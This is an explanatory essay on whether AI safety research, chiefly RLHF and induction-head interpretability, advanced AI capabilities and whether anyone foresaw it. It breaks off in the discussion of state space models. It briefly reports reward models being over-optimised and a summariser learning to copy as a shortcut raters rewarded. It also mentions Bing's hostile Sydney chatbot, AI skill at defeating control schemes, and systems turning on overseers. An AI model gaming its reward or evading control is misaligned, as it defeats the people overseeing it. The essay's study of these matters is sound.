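# Predicting the capability side effects of AI safety research before publication

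## What counts as foreseeing a capability side effect

AI safety research aims to prevent harm from AI systems, for instance by making them more honest or by explaining how they reach their outputs. Some of its results have also helped people build more capable systems. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Other safety results raised the worry that they would also advance capabilities, but no comparable gain has followed so far. A researcher therefore has to ask, before posting a safety paper, whether it will contribute more to safety or to capabilities.

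Publication is almost irreversible. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, point out that readers may have saved a post before its author deletes it, and that anyone who remembers the method can rebuild it. But if a paper is withheld, other safety researchers cannot build on it or find its mistakes, and newcomers who have published nothing have trouble getting noticed. Hobbhahn and Chan favour publishing as long as the work does not advance capabilities more than alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them), though they add that this is "often hard to predict in advance".

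Most of the results in dispute concern language models, which developers train in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next word or word fragment in an enormous quantity of text, while the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right continuation more probable. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but follows instructions poorly. Fine-tuning comes next and is usually much shorter. Developers train the model on chosen examples, or reward the outputs they want, until it answers questions and does as users ask. RLHF and many other safety techniques belong to this stage. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), new techniques that improve performance after initial training have driven recent gains in capability. Safety researchers and capability researchers therefore often work on the same part of the process.

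### Capability and commercial value

A capability side effect is a gain in the general abilities of AI systems that results from safety research. The literature also calls this a "capabilities externality". *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) explains the term with three models. A researcher wants to improve model A's score on a safety metric, such as how reliably it flags inputs unlike anything in its training. One method produces model B, which scores better on that metric and performs ordinary tasks about as well as before. Another produces model C, which also improves on ordinary tasks, and this additional improvement is the externality. Hendrycks and Mazeika regard only model B as a clear gain for safety, because a more intelligent model avoids more mistakes but can also do more damage.

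They use "general capabilities" to mean things like accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and decision-making in typical environments. For a language model, these include coding, prediction and following instructions. They ask safety researchers to measure both quantities before claiming progress. But these measurements cover only the researcher's own model, and a side effect can also appear years later in a system that someone else builds with the same idea. An author could therefore publish a perfect example of model B and still cause a large side effect.

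People often use "capabilities" more loosely to mean anything that makes AI worth more money, and this can change whether a paper counts as having a capability side effect. For example, Hendrycks and Mazeika divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty. Accuracy is plainly a general capability. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and improving it doesn't add to the model's knowledge. But a search company would pay for a better-calibrated model, because confident falsehoods are a good reason not to offer a chatbot to customers. A paper on calibration may therefore have a considerable commercial effect without having a capability side effect in the stricter sense.

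It is better to record commercial value separately from capability gains. Commercial value can eventually lead to capability gains, because revenue pays for larger training runs. But if it counted as a capability side effect, almost any safety work that solves a problem customers have would qualify, and a warning that applies to nearly every paper cannot help an author decide about one of them. Counting only capability gains misses some real effects, but it means that test scores can prove a forecast wrong.

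### Five questions for each case

Whether anyone foresaw a side effect turns on five questions:

1. Who forecast what, and when?
2. By which path did the effect come?
3. How long was the lag?
4. How large was the effect?
5. Would it have come anyway?

An advance judgment is a forecast of a result's side effects made before anyone could observe them. The forecast is a hit if the effect occurred and a false alarm if it did not occur within the period examined. An effect that nobody forecast is a miss. For the remaining papers, presumably the great majority, nobody forecast a side effect and none occurred.

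To count as having foreseen the capability side effect of a particular result, a forecaster has to say roughly what gain will follow from it, so the wording of a forecast matters as much as its date. "Understanding neural networks better will help people improve them" is too general, because it covers the whole of interpretability, the research that explains a model's behaviour by studying its internal computations. It gives no reason to hold back one interpretability paper rather than another.

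The path is the chain of later work through which a safety result contributes to a more capable system. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* uses the idea of a technology tree, in which one discovery is a prerequisite for several later ones, good and bad. Some nuclear technology can by itself be used to produce either electricity or bombs. But a safety result in the middle of a technology tree may be harmless by itself, and its effect depends on what other people add. For interpretability, Hobbhahn and Chan describe three paths.

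On the path of direct insight, the interpretability work itself reveals a way to improve models. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no such case in 2023; the attempts they had seen to make networks easier to interpret had not made them more capable. Potts offers a possible example in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Researchers have long studied attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs other words in a text as it processes each one, and "attention sinks", positions that receive far more attention than their meaning seems to warrant. Potts credits this research with numerous fundamental improvements, but grants that much of it may have been ad hoc analysis, unlike the structured work typical of the field. The example is therefore better evidence that direct insight can happen than that safety papers often produce it.

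A finding can also motivate other people's work. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic described induction heads, components that help a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Two later capability papers cited that work as a core motivation, and Hobbhahn and Chan report that the papers' authors confirmed this.

The remaining path is faster iteration. If a tool could reliably show whether a network had learned a certain concept, a team fine-tuning a model to learn it could check after every attempt and would get through more attempts in a month.

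Motivation looks like the hardest of these paths to foresee, though Hobbhahn and Chan do not rank them by predictability. Authors can test for a direct gain before they publish, since it would show up in their own model. Toolmakers can at least ask who would want their tool, even if companies then use it privately. Motivation depends on an idea that someone else has not had yet. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who contributed an opinion to Hobbhahn and Chan's post, thinks authors should ask whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher. He considers worrying about fundamental insights that someone later builds on "too hard and paralysing to be worthwhile". He counts induction heads as a direct effect, so the line between the two is not sharp. A commenter on the post doubted that anyone could tell in advance which insights favour alignment over capabilities, and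 expected the field to find out only years after publication.

The lag is the time between publication and the first clear capability use. A citation in a capability paper can date that use, but a company may have used the work earlier without leaving a public trace, so the measured lag is often only an upper limit. Long lags also slow learning, because a researcher who waits five years to see whether a forecast came true gets few chances to improve.

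Hobbhahn and Chan observe that the effects of research findings are heavy-tailed in size, meaning that most findings lead to little and a few have enormous consequences. Their example is the paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. So five minor publications that caused no harm are little evidence that a major one will be harmless. A heavy tail also suggests that only a small fraction of comparable results (the base rate) turn out to have a large side effect.

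The counterfactual share of a capability gain is the part that would have come later, or not at all, without the safety result. If another group would have found the same method a year later, the safety paper accounts for only that year's head start, even if many products now use the method.

*The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* reproduces a rough method from Paul Christiano, one of the developers of RLHF, for estimating how much safety research as a whole contributes to capabilities. Let A be safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers, which Christiano guesses is 1% or 10%, depending on how broadly one defines safety work. Let B be how much they speed up capabilities when they choose projects without considering side effects, relative to what they would add by working on capabilities directly. Their combined contribution is then about A × B. If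 both were 10%, it would be 1%. This suggests that the average safety paper adds little to capabilities, but it is a much weaker guide to any single paper, because in a heavy-tailed field a handful of papers could account for nearly all of that 1%.

People also disagree about the counterfactual share in a 2026 debate on the forum LessWrong, under the post *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*. They discuss whether to make AI systems better at skills that alignment research needs, such as philosophical reasoning. The worry is that companies would see a technique succeed on one narrow skill and apply it to many others. A critic replied that AI companies already push so hard on general skills, including AI research itself, that outsiders can add little. The critic worried more about dangerous skills that nobody is trying to train, such as finding flaws in the schemes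 developers use to control AI systems, because a few researchers could make most of the difference there. If the critic is right, a side effect on reasoning or coding may be easy to predict and still have a small counterfactual share.

### Three traps of hindsight

Once people know what happened, they tend to misremember their earlier predictions as closer to the actual outcome. Groß and Bayen (2021), in *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, include this tendency in hindsight bias. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, tested for it around President Nixon's trips to Peking and Moscow in 1972. Before a trip, they asked students in Israel to estimate the probabilities of fifteen possible outcomes, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. After the trip, they asked the same students, without warning, to recall their estimates.

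About three-quarters of the students tended to recall higher probabilities than they had given to events they believed had happened. The proportion was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The bias was weak for events that students believed had not happened, with only 57% tending to recall lower probabilities than they had given. The lines that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to typical answers imply that a student who had given an event a 20% chance would remember giving it about 61% if they believed it had happened, and about 20% if they believed it had not.

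Later evidence mostly supports hindsight bias. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found it again in people recalling their own earlier judgments. FORRT, an organisation for reproducible research, keeps a catalogue of replications. Its entry *On the psychology of experimental surprises* covers a 1977 study of judgments about scientific experiments and a 2021 replication with 608 people that found a moderate effect. Another entry, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, covers a separate experiment from 1975 and lists one successful replication and two failures. The memory result is the relevant one for safety research, because a scientist who gave a technique a one in five chance of spreading to commercial products may, after it has spread, sincerely recall having expected it. A dated document is therefore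 much better evidence of foresight than an interview.

Judging forecasts only by famous cases also makes people who issue many warnings look more accurate than they are. Stephen Casper, in an opinion printed with Hobbhahn and Chan's post, remarked that the success of RLHF had prompted "hasty retrospectives" on whether it was good for the world. Papers that led to nothing get no retrospectives. A critic might warn about 50 of 100 safety papers, including four of the five that turn out to have large side effects. Someone who studies only those five will find the critic right four times out of five, even though 46 of the 50 warnings were false alarms. A fair test has to include results that people feared but that had little effect.

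The absence of capability gains in those results does not mean that none will follow. Hobbhahn and Chan suspect that interpretability will help capabilities in proportion to its usefulness for alignment. They also suspect that it had produced few capability gains by 2023 because its methods lagged too far behind the best models to be useful for either purpose. Soares (2023), in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, holds that there are reasons to keep even interpretability research closed, though he allows that other considerations may outweigh them. His title warns of danger only if the research succeeds, so a few years without capability gains are little evidence against it.

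The same reasoning can protect a bad forecast indefinitely, since its author can always answer that the effect hasn't happened yet. A deadline would prevent this, and a stated condition would too, up to a point. One contributor to Hobbhahn and Chan's post expected a high risk of massive capability gains once researchers understood language models well enough to write one by hand, in ordinary code, that performed about as well as GPT-2, a model from 2019. If researchers reach that point and no gains follow, the forecast was wrong. Until then, the absence of gains is almost no evidence either way.

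## Human feedback training, from 2017 to ChatGPT

RLHF began as a safety project and is now a routine step in building commercial chatbots. People still disagree about how much it advanced AI capabilities and whether anyone foresaw that effect.

Christiano wrote his first post on the topic in 2015. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a January 2023 post, he explains that he thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people rate its actions and train it to produce actions they rate highly. He expected serious difficulties, because the consequences of an action can be hard to evaluate and because a system might turn on its overseers too quickly for anyone to correct it. But before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to considered training on expensive human judgments impractical, so those difficulties did not interest them. Christiano worked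 on RLHF partly to get other people working on fixes.

### How RLHF works

A developer starts with a model that already does the task to some extent. For a chatbot, this is usually a pretrained language model that the developer has trained further on good answers that people wrote. This further training, called supervised fine-tuning, is also the main alternative to RLHF, so much of the later dispute is about how far developers could have got with it alone.

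Next, the model produces several answers to the same request, and a rater picks the best or ranks them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used comparisons because people found it much easier to compare two results consistently than to score each one.

The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, a separate network that gives each answer a number, r. The numbers have to predict the raters' choices. For two answers A and B, the formula is:

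P(rater prefers A) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If A scores one point higher it is 73%, and with a two-point lead it is 88%. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict how often the stronger one wins. For each comparison, the training program computes a loss of −log P, where P is the chance the reward model gave to the answer the rater chose, and adjusts the network to reduce this loss. Confident mistakes therefore produce large losses. The loss is 0.13 when P is 88% and 2.1 when P is 12%.

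Once the reward model works, it can score any number of answers that nobody has read. The developer then trains the language model by reinforcement learning: the model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more probable. The developer also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

R = r(answer) − β × log(p_new(answer) / p_start(answer))

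Here p_new and p_start are the probabilities that the current model and the starting model give to the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become 20 times as probable loses about 0.3 points.

The penalty is necessary because the reward model is only reliable for answers similar to those that raters have compared. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained several models to write summaries that would score highly on an early reward model, varying the strength of the penalty. A little of this training improved the summaries, but with more, raters liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with the raters' preferences.

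*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) shows that if training reached the exact optimum of the formula, the new probability of each answer would be proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β). An answer that the starting model would never write would stay at zero. But a good answer that it wrote once in a thousand attempts could become the usual one. With β at 0.1, a lead of 0.7 points in reward multiplies an answer's odds about a thousandfold. In theory, then, RLHF mostly brings out abilities that a model already has from pretraining, which makes it harder to say how much capability RLHF adds.

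### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

In the 2017 experiments, which did not involve language, Christiano and colleagues trained programs to control simulated robots and play Atari games. The programs learned from raters who compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, and received no game score or other built-in reward. With 700 comparisons, they did nearly as well on eight robot tasks as programs that received the true reward. With 5,500 comparisons, they made substantial progress on most of the seven Atari games, but the one that played Qbert never learned to beat the first level. Christiano and colleagues also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, which had no obvious reward formula, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

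The important result was the cost of human feedback. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. Human feedback now cost roughly as much as computing, which answered the objection that had kept other researchers away.

Christiano had joined OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, and wanted to move on to language models quickly. According to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a prototype in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to scale up, and a full version took about 2.5 times as long as he had expected. Geoffrey Irving, who had joined OpenAI in 2017, started a larger team in 2018. Ziegler and colleagues published the team's first results in September 2019.

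Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. For continuing stories in a cheerful or vivid style, 5,000 comparisons were enough to train a model whose text raters preferred to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarization went less well. After 60,000 comparisons, the model copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Raters still preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to ones written by people 96% of the time. The researchers suspected that the model had learned to copy because raters were using copying as a quick test of accuracy.

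Stiennon and colleagues fixed much of this a year later by working closely with their raters and monitoring how often the raters agreed with the researchers. After RLHF, people preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model's summary to the one the Reddit user had written 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Only about five percentage points of the advantage came from longer summaries. The models also wrote good summaries of news articles, although they had trained only on Reddit posts.

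In March 2022, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to nearly everything OpenAI's customers asked for (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). They started with GPT-3, whose largest version has 175 billion parameters, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked outputs, four to nine at a time, which produced 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons for each request.

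Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. The smaller model didn't necessarily know more than GPT-3, which had learned to continue text, and on the internet a request is often followed by more requests. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it replied with three more suggestions for stories, while InstructGPT started telling the story. Fine-tuning the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

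OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free website where anyone could talk to a model of this kind. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January.

### Forecasts made before ChatGPT

The early texts about learning from human judgment are mostly about aims. *Concrete approval-directed agents*, one of Christiano's first proposals, assumes a powerful reinforcement learning algorithm and discusses how to make a system act in line with its user's values. Christiano wanted AI systems to become reliably more helpful as they became more capable. This goal for safety work implies nothing about whether the work would speed up AI.

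The 2017 paper comes closer to a forecast because it describes a capability gain and gives a reason to expect it. Many tasks have goals that are hard to write down as a reward, and Christiano and colleagues wrote in their introduction that overcoming this limit would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL" and could extend the reach of machine learning in general. But machine learning papers routinely include claims of wide usefulness, and very few lead to anything like ChatGPT, so the sentence would have been weak evidence to a reader at the time.

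The most specific early forecast is from September 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Stiennon and colleagues listed tasks their method could apply to, with dialogue first, followed by translation, question answering, speech and music. In their broader impacts section, they called their techniques generic and expected the implications to be quite broad. They warned that someone could use human feedback to make a model more persuasive or to make people dependent on it. They also expected potentially significant job losses, because the method would help machines do things that only people had been able to do. They did not discuss whether the method would bring more money into AI or make companies compete harder.

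Ouyang and colleagues did not discuss that in their impact section either, although they had much stronger evidence by then. They warned there that models which follow instructions better are easier to misuse. Elsewhere they concluded that RLHF had made models more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size would, and that spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones, at least for what their customers wanted. A reader interested in side effects could have inferred the commercial consequences from that passage.

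They also had a safety reason to make RLHF attractive to developers, so its usefulness was partly intended. RLHF at first lowered performance on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, which they called an "alignment tax". They argued that developers might not adopt a technique with a high tax, and they reduced it by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning. If companies only use safety methods that have few drawbacks for them, the methods they adopt will tend to be ones that also improve their products.

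Hendrycks and Mazeika were the first of these authors to describe the gain as a problem for safety research. Their paper appeared in June 2022, though the wording that circulates may come from a revision later that year. They warned that teaching models people's preferences about tasks such as summarising, answering questions and writing code can have "predictable capabilities externalities", because users prefer smarter models. They noted that search engines, advertising and translation systems already used human feedback to improve their products. They suggested that researchers instead model more timeless values, such as friendship, knowledge and the considerations that moral philosophers study.

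The warning was right about the mechanism and came about five months before ChatGPT. But it came three months after the InstructGPT results and five years after the 2017 paper, so it partly described something that had already happened and was too late to affect the decision to publish the method.

Other evidence of foresight depends on memory. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote under Christiano's post that he had argued for two years that RLHF was removing obstacles to commercial use. He recalled that Christiano had doubted RLHF would have as large an effect as it did in ChatGPT, reasoning that capability researchers would already be working on it if it were that valuable. Habryka added that he might be misremembering, and that some of the conversations were online and could be checked. Christiano replied that he had always expected someone to develop RLHF eventually. Both men wrote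 after ChatGPT's success, so hindsight may have biased their accounts.

### The dispute between Christiano and Habryka

In the original text of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano argued that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because training on examples worked nearly as well and other quick fixes could deal with many obvious problems. He expected RLHF to matter more over time, but he also thought that as it did, it would become more certain that someone else would have developed it. Habryka found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT. He thought RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT alone had done as much for capabilities as about $10 billion of additional investment.

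Their estimates look further apart than they are, because they cover different things:

| Who | Cause | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | Progress a few tenths of a percent faster; powerful AI perhaps a few days sooner |
| Christiano | A lasting 2–5% rise in AI investment | 1–2 weeks sooner |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks sooner |
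| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | About $10 billion more investment; 8–16 weeks sooner |
| Habryka | RLHF's part in ChatGPT's impact | At least half |

Christiano calls his estimate of a few days, or 0.3%, a wild guess, but the two numbers are consistent, since the years from 2017 to 2020 contain about 1,460 days and 0.3% of that is a little over four days. He added the estimate in a footnote long after he published the post, because readers had understood him in very different ways. The footnote also softens the original wording, conceding that in some sense this is a large acceleration for one person and that it would be wrong to dismiss it as "not that important". He guesses that he was among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI in those years, but not among the top ten. He still thinks that people overestimate what RLHF does compared with other ways of training.

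The $10 billion figure was less contentious than the argument around it. Christiano first objected that it left no room for other causes, such as the decisions of Google's leaders or the existence of OpenAI. Habryka replied that he was counting nearly everything companies spent on AI, which he put at $200–500 billion for 2023. He guessed that this total could easily vary by half from year to year, and that successful products accounted for half of that variation, or $50–125 billion. To have added $10 billion, ChatGPT would need to account for 8–20% of that amount, which he found reasonable for by far the biggest AI product in years. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised investment by 2–5%. Another commenter thought Habryka's total was far too high and guessed that the major companies would spend about $50 billion. In that case, $10 billion would be a fifth of the total and much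 harder to believe.

Most of the remaining gap comes from converting money into time. Habryka thought the investment ChatGPT attracted would bring powerful AI closer three to five times as effectively as other AI spending, because more of it would go directly towards that goal. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference by starting a race between Google and Microsoft, which raised his average further. Neither he nor Christiano offered data for the conversion, and Habryka described his multiplier as a guess with huge uncertainty.

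Christiano also argued that an early acceleration is partly offset later. Without RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then increased their spending more abruptly once they noticed. On this view, slower progress in later years would cancel some of the weeks gained in 2022. Habryka's concern about a race suggests that the acceleration could instead persist, since a company that enters the field because of ChatGPT may stay in it for decades.

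Habryka assigned at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, or at least 4 to 8 of the 8 to 16 weeks he estimated. Christiano thought the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had trained ChatGPT by supervised learning on good conversations. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it used a chat format, was easy to access, and reached a public that had not noticed how good language models had become. If he is right, RLHF accounts for only a small share of ChatGPT's impact, however large that impact was.

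They also divided credit between people differently. Christiano thought others would have filled the gap. He believed John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and Schulman was a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial use. Habryka wanted to see RLHF teams at companies with no connection to Christiano's circle, and he excluded Anthropic because many of its staff came from OpenAI.

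Even with perfect information, the credit need not add up to 100%. One commenter gave the example of two founders who would not have started their company without each other. Each is responsible for the whole company in the counterfactual sense, so their shares add up to 200%. Safety researchers at OpenAI were in a similar position, because RLHF needed a strong language model and the models needed something like RLHF to be easy to use. Christiano thought the stronger case against safety researchers was that they had helped train language models at all.

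### Could supervised training have done the same?

Ouyang and colleagues compared RLHF with supervised training directly. Raters liked GPT-3 least, followed by GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt, then a model trained on example answers, and they liked the RLHF models best. They preferred InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter supervised model 73% of the time. That advantage is too large to say that supervised training did "nearly as well", at least in terms of users' preferences.

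The comparison is somewhat unfair to supervised training, however. The supervised model learned from about 13,000 requests with example answers, while InstructGPT learned from those and from rankings of answers to 33,000 requests. A company that didn't know about RLHF could have spent the extra money on more and better examples. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that their own work had the same gap because an equivalent amount of high-quality examples was too expensive to collect.

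Another comparison is between two models that OpenAI sold to developers in 2022. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised learning on answers that people had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 by RLHF. Christiano considered the difference between the two models modest. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, someone who had worked with OpenAI's models most days for a year agreed, and said the big improvement had come between the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002. Another commenter, who had run small tests of whether the models could pass as human, found text-davinci-002 unimpressive and ChatGPT clearly better on the day of its release.

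These are impressions, and OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models. Text-davinci-002 is also a poor example of a world without RLHF, because it learned from model outputs that people had scored, which some commenters counted as a form of reinforcement learning. But the two models are evidence against Habryka's claim that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, because both were built on GPT-3.5, a newer pretrained model than GPT-3.

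In February 2023, Microsoft launched a Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, that became notorious for hostile replies. Habryka took it as evidence for his view, since Microsoft had reportedly used supervised training without RLHF and ended up with a product he considered economically unviable. Others in the discussion blamed careless training. For example, Sydney repeated itself a great deal, but text-davinci-002 did not, although it had no RLHF either. One commenter suggested a compromise that fits most of this evidence, which is that RLHF may be only slightly better than supervised training at producing good answers but considerably better at preventing terrible ones. A company worried about its reputation might care more about preventing terrible answers, in which case benchmark averages would understate the commercial value of RLHF.

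Exam results suggest that RLHF added little knowledge or problem-solving ability to GPT-4, which supports Christiano on a narrower point. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the model before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. The score on the quantitative part of an American graduate entrance exam rose from 57.5% to 67.5%, but the score on the mathematics part of a college entrance exam fell from 91.4% to 86.2%. One would expect little change on average if RLHF mainly raises the probability of answers that the model could already give.

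But multiple-choice questions don't test most of what RLHF is for, because the model only has to pick a letter. OpenAI noted that it could not fairly compare the two versions on questions with written answers, where the ability to follow instructions probably helps. The difference can be large. In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, human graders gave two pretrained models, DeepSeek V3 Base and Ministral 3 14B Base, less than 3% of the available points, far below the fine-tuned versions of the same models. The pretrained models answered every question, but their answers rarely contained the analysis requested. The whole gap cannot be attributed to RLHF, because the fine-tuned versions had been through every stage of later training, and the prompts and length limits also differed.

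Following instructions is a general capability, so improving it counts as a side effect even if exam scores stay the same. The evidence suggests that fine-tuning greatly improved it, that supervised training could have produced much of that gain, and that RLHF added a further improvement that users noticed.

### Who else was working on it

RLHF built on much earlier work outside safety research. Christiano and colleagues cited a long line of research on learning from human ratings and rankings, going back to at least 2011, and wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as two earlier papers. Their contribution was to make it work with large neural networks. The penalty for drift came from research on generating music and dialogue. Ziegler and colleagues also reported that Böhm and colleagues had independently trained a summarising model on human evaluations with reinforcement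 learning in the same year.

So the idea would almost certainly have reached language models without OpenAI's safety team. It is less clear that another company would have turned it into a product by 2022. Habryka noted that no other lab focused on capabilities, except Anthropic, had set up its own RLHF system by the time ChatGPT came out. Christiano's team had spent years building the software and learning to manage raters, and other companies could later copy an approach they knew would work.

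Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length before answering, often with rewards for answers that a program can check. Like RLHF, this method uses reinforcement learning to fine-tune a pretrained language model, but it can do without the distinctive parts of RLHF, which are human comparisons and the reward model trained on them. Ziegler and colleagues listed examples from 2015 onwards in which researchers had used reinforcement learning on automatic scores to train language systems, for instance for translation. RLHF therefore gave developers of reasoning models some engineering experience and some confidence that the method works at scale, but the idea of rewarding a language model automatically is older. Separate safety research on rewarding individual steps of reasoning may also have influenced these models.

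### The five questions applied to RLHF

The developers of RLHF forecast the kind of gain that followed. Stiennon and colleagues made a successful forecast, because they named dialogue and expected machines to take over human tasks. Hendrycks and Mazeika also deserve some credit, although part of the effect was already visible when they wrote. None of these papers forecast a surge of investment or a race between companies, the effects that Habryka worries about most. Habryka may have foreseen these effects, but confirming that would require a dated message.

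Human feedback training had a direct side effect on capabilities, because OpenAI used it to make its models follow instructions. Some of the same people worked on both the safety research and the product. The method also had an indirect effect, because ChatGPT attracted investment that paid for more capable models. Nearly all of the estimates in weeks depend on commercial value turning into capability in this way.

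The InstructGPT paper appeared four years and nine months after the 2017 paper and two and a half years after the first language-model results in 2019. ChatGPT followed almost nine months later. An author who had looked for effects a year or two after the 2017 paper would have concluded that it was harmless.

The size of RLHF's effect depends on how it is measured. RLHF barely changed GPT-4's multiple-choice scores, but it made people like InstructGPT's answers much more. Estimates of how much it sped up the arrival of powerful AI range from almost nothing to a couple of months, and most of that range comes from untested guesses about investment.

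Something like RLHF would very probably have come anyway, given the earlier research and the strong commercial reasons to make language models easier to use. The safety team's counterfactual effect was therefore to bring it forward by an unknown amount of time, and the benefits Christiano claims for the work are limited to what that extra time made possible. He thinks it was valuable to develop RLHF early so that researchers could move on to harder problems, but he admits that most of the follow-up work did not go well with models as weak as GPT-3. He had expected methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, to become interesting with models about a hundredth the size they turned out to need.

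## Induction heads and the search for alternatives to attention

The developers of RLHF could measure its effect on their own models. Anthropic's work on induction heads had no such effect because it only described something language models already did. Any capability gain had to come from other people using that description to design something new. Some did so within ten months, and many large open models now use layers loosely related to their design. People disagree about how much of this the original finding caused.

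### Attention and its cost

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or word fragments. In a transformer, attention is the step that moves information between tokens. For each token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The query encodes what kind of earlier token would be useful at this point, the key encodes what the token has to offer later ones, and the value is the information it passes on. The layer compares token i's query with the key of every token up to that point and turns the results into weights:

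weight(i, j) = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

Here d is the length of the lists, and the sum runs over all tokens m up to i. The output for token i is the weighted average of the values, using these weights. If three tokens have scaled scores of 4, 1 and 0, the first gets about 94% of the weight. A layer usually contains several attention heads, each with its own queries, keys and values.

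The number of comparisons attention makes grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 1,000 tokens has about 500,000 pairs, and one of 100,000 tokens has about 5 billion. The model also has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory while it writes. A method whose number of steps grows as n log n would need about 10,000 steps for the short text and 1.7 million for the long one. These counts are not running times, because the steps differ in size, but the difference in growth is why researchers were looking for a replacement for attention before anyone had described induction heads.

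### How an induction head works

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current one last time (prefix matching) and make that token more likely as the next output (copying). For example, if A was followed by B earlier and A appears again, the head makes B more likely.

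Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". In small models, two heads in different layers share the work:

1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the token after it. The first "sat" now carries a mark meaning "the token before me was *cat*".
2. At the second "cat", the induction head's query matches tokens with that mark. It therefore attends to "sat", even though "sat" and "cat" have little in common.
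3. The head copies "sat" into the prediction. Once the model has written "sat", the same steps promote "on".

The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training. It needs two layers, and Anthropic's researchers had found induction heads in two-layer models but not in one-layer ones.

Olsson and colleagues also proposed, more ambitiously, that induction heads might account for most in-context learning. They define in-context learning as a model's tendency to predict later tokens better than earlier ones because it has more preceding text to use. They studied 34 transformers during training and disabled individual heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads formed just as in-context learning suddenly improved, and disabling these heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational.

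They did this for safety reasons. They hoped reverse-engineering models would help researchers fix present safety problems and anticipate future ones. In-context learning also makes it harder to predict how a model will behave after a long text.

### H3 and the recall tests

One candidate to replace attention was the state space model, which reads tokens in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size:

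x_i = A x_(i−1) + B u_i
y_i = C x_i + D u_i

The input at step i is u_i, the summary is x_i and the output is y_i. Training sets the matrices A, B, C and D, which stay the same at every step, so the weight of each earlier input in the output depends only on how long ago it came. This operation is called a convolution, and the fast Fourier transform can compute it for a text of length n in about n log n operations. But an induction head has to find the earlier "cat" wherever it is, and a fixed rule about distance cannot do that.

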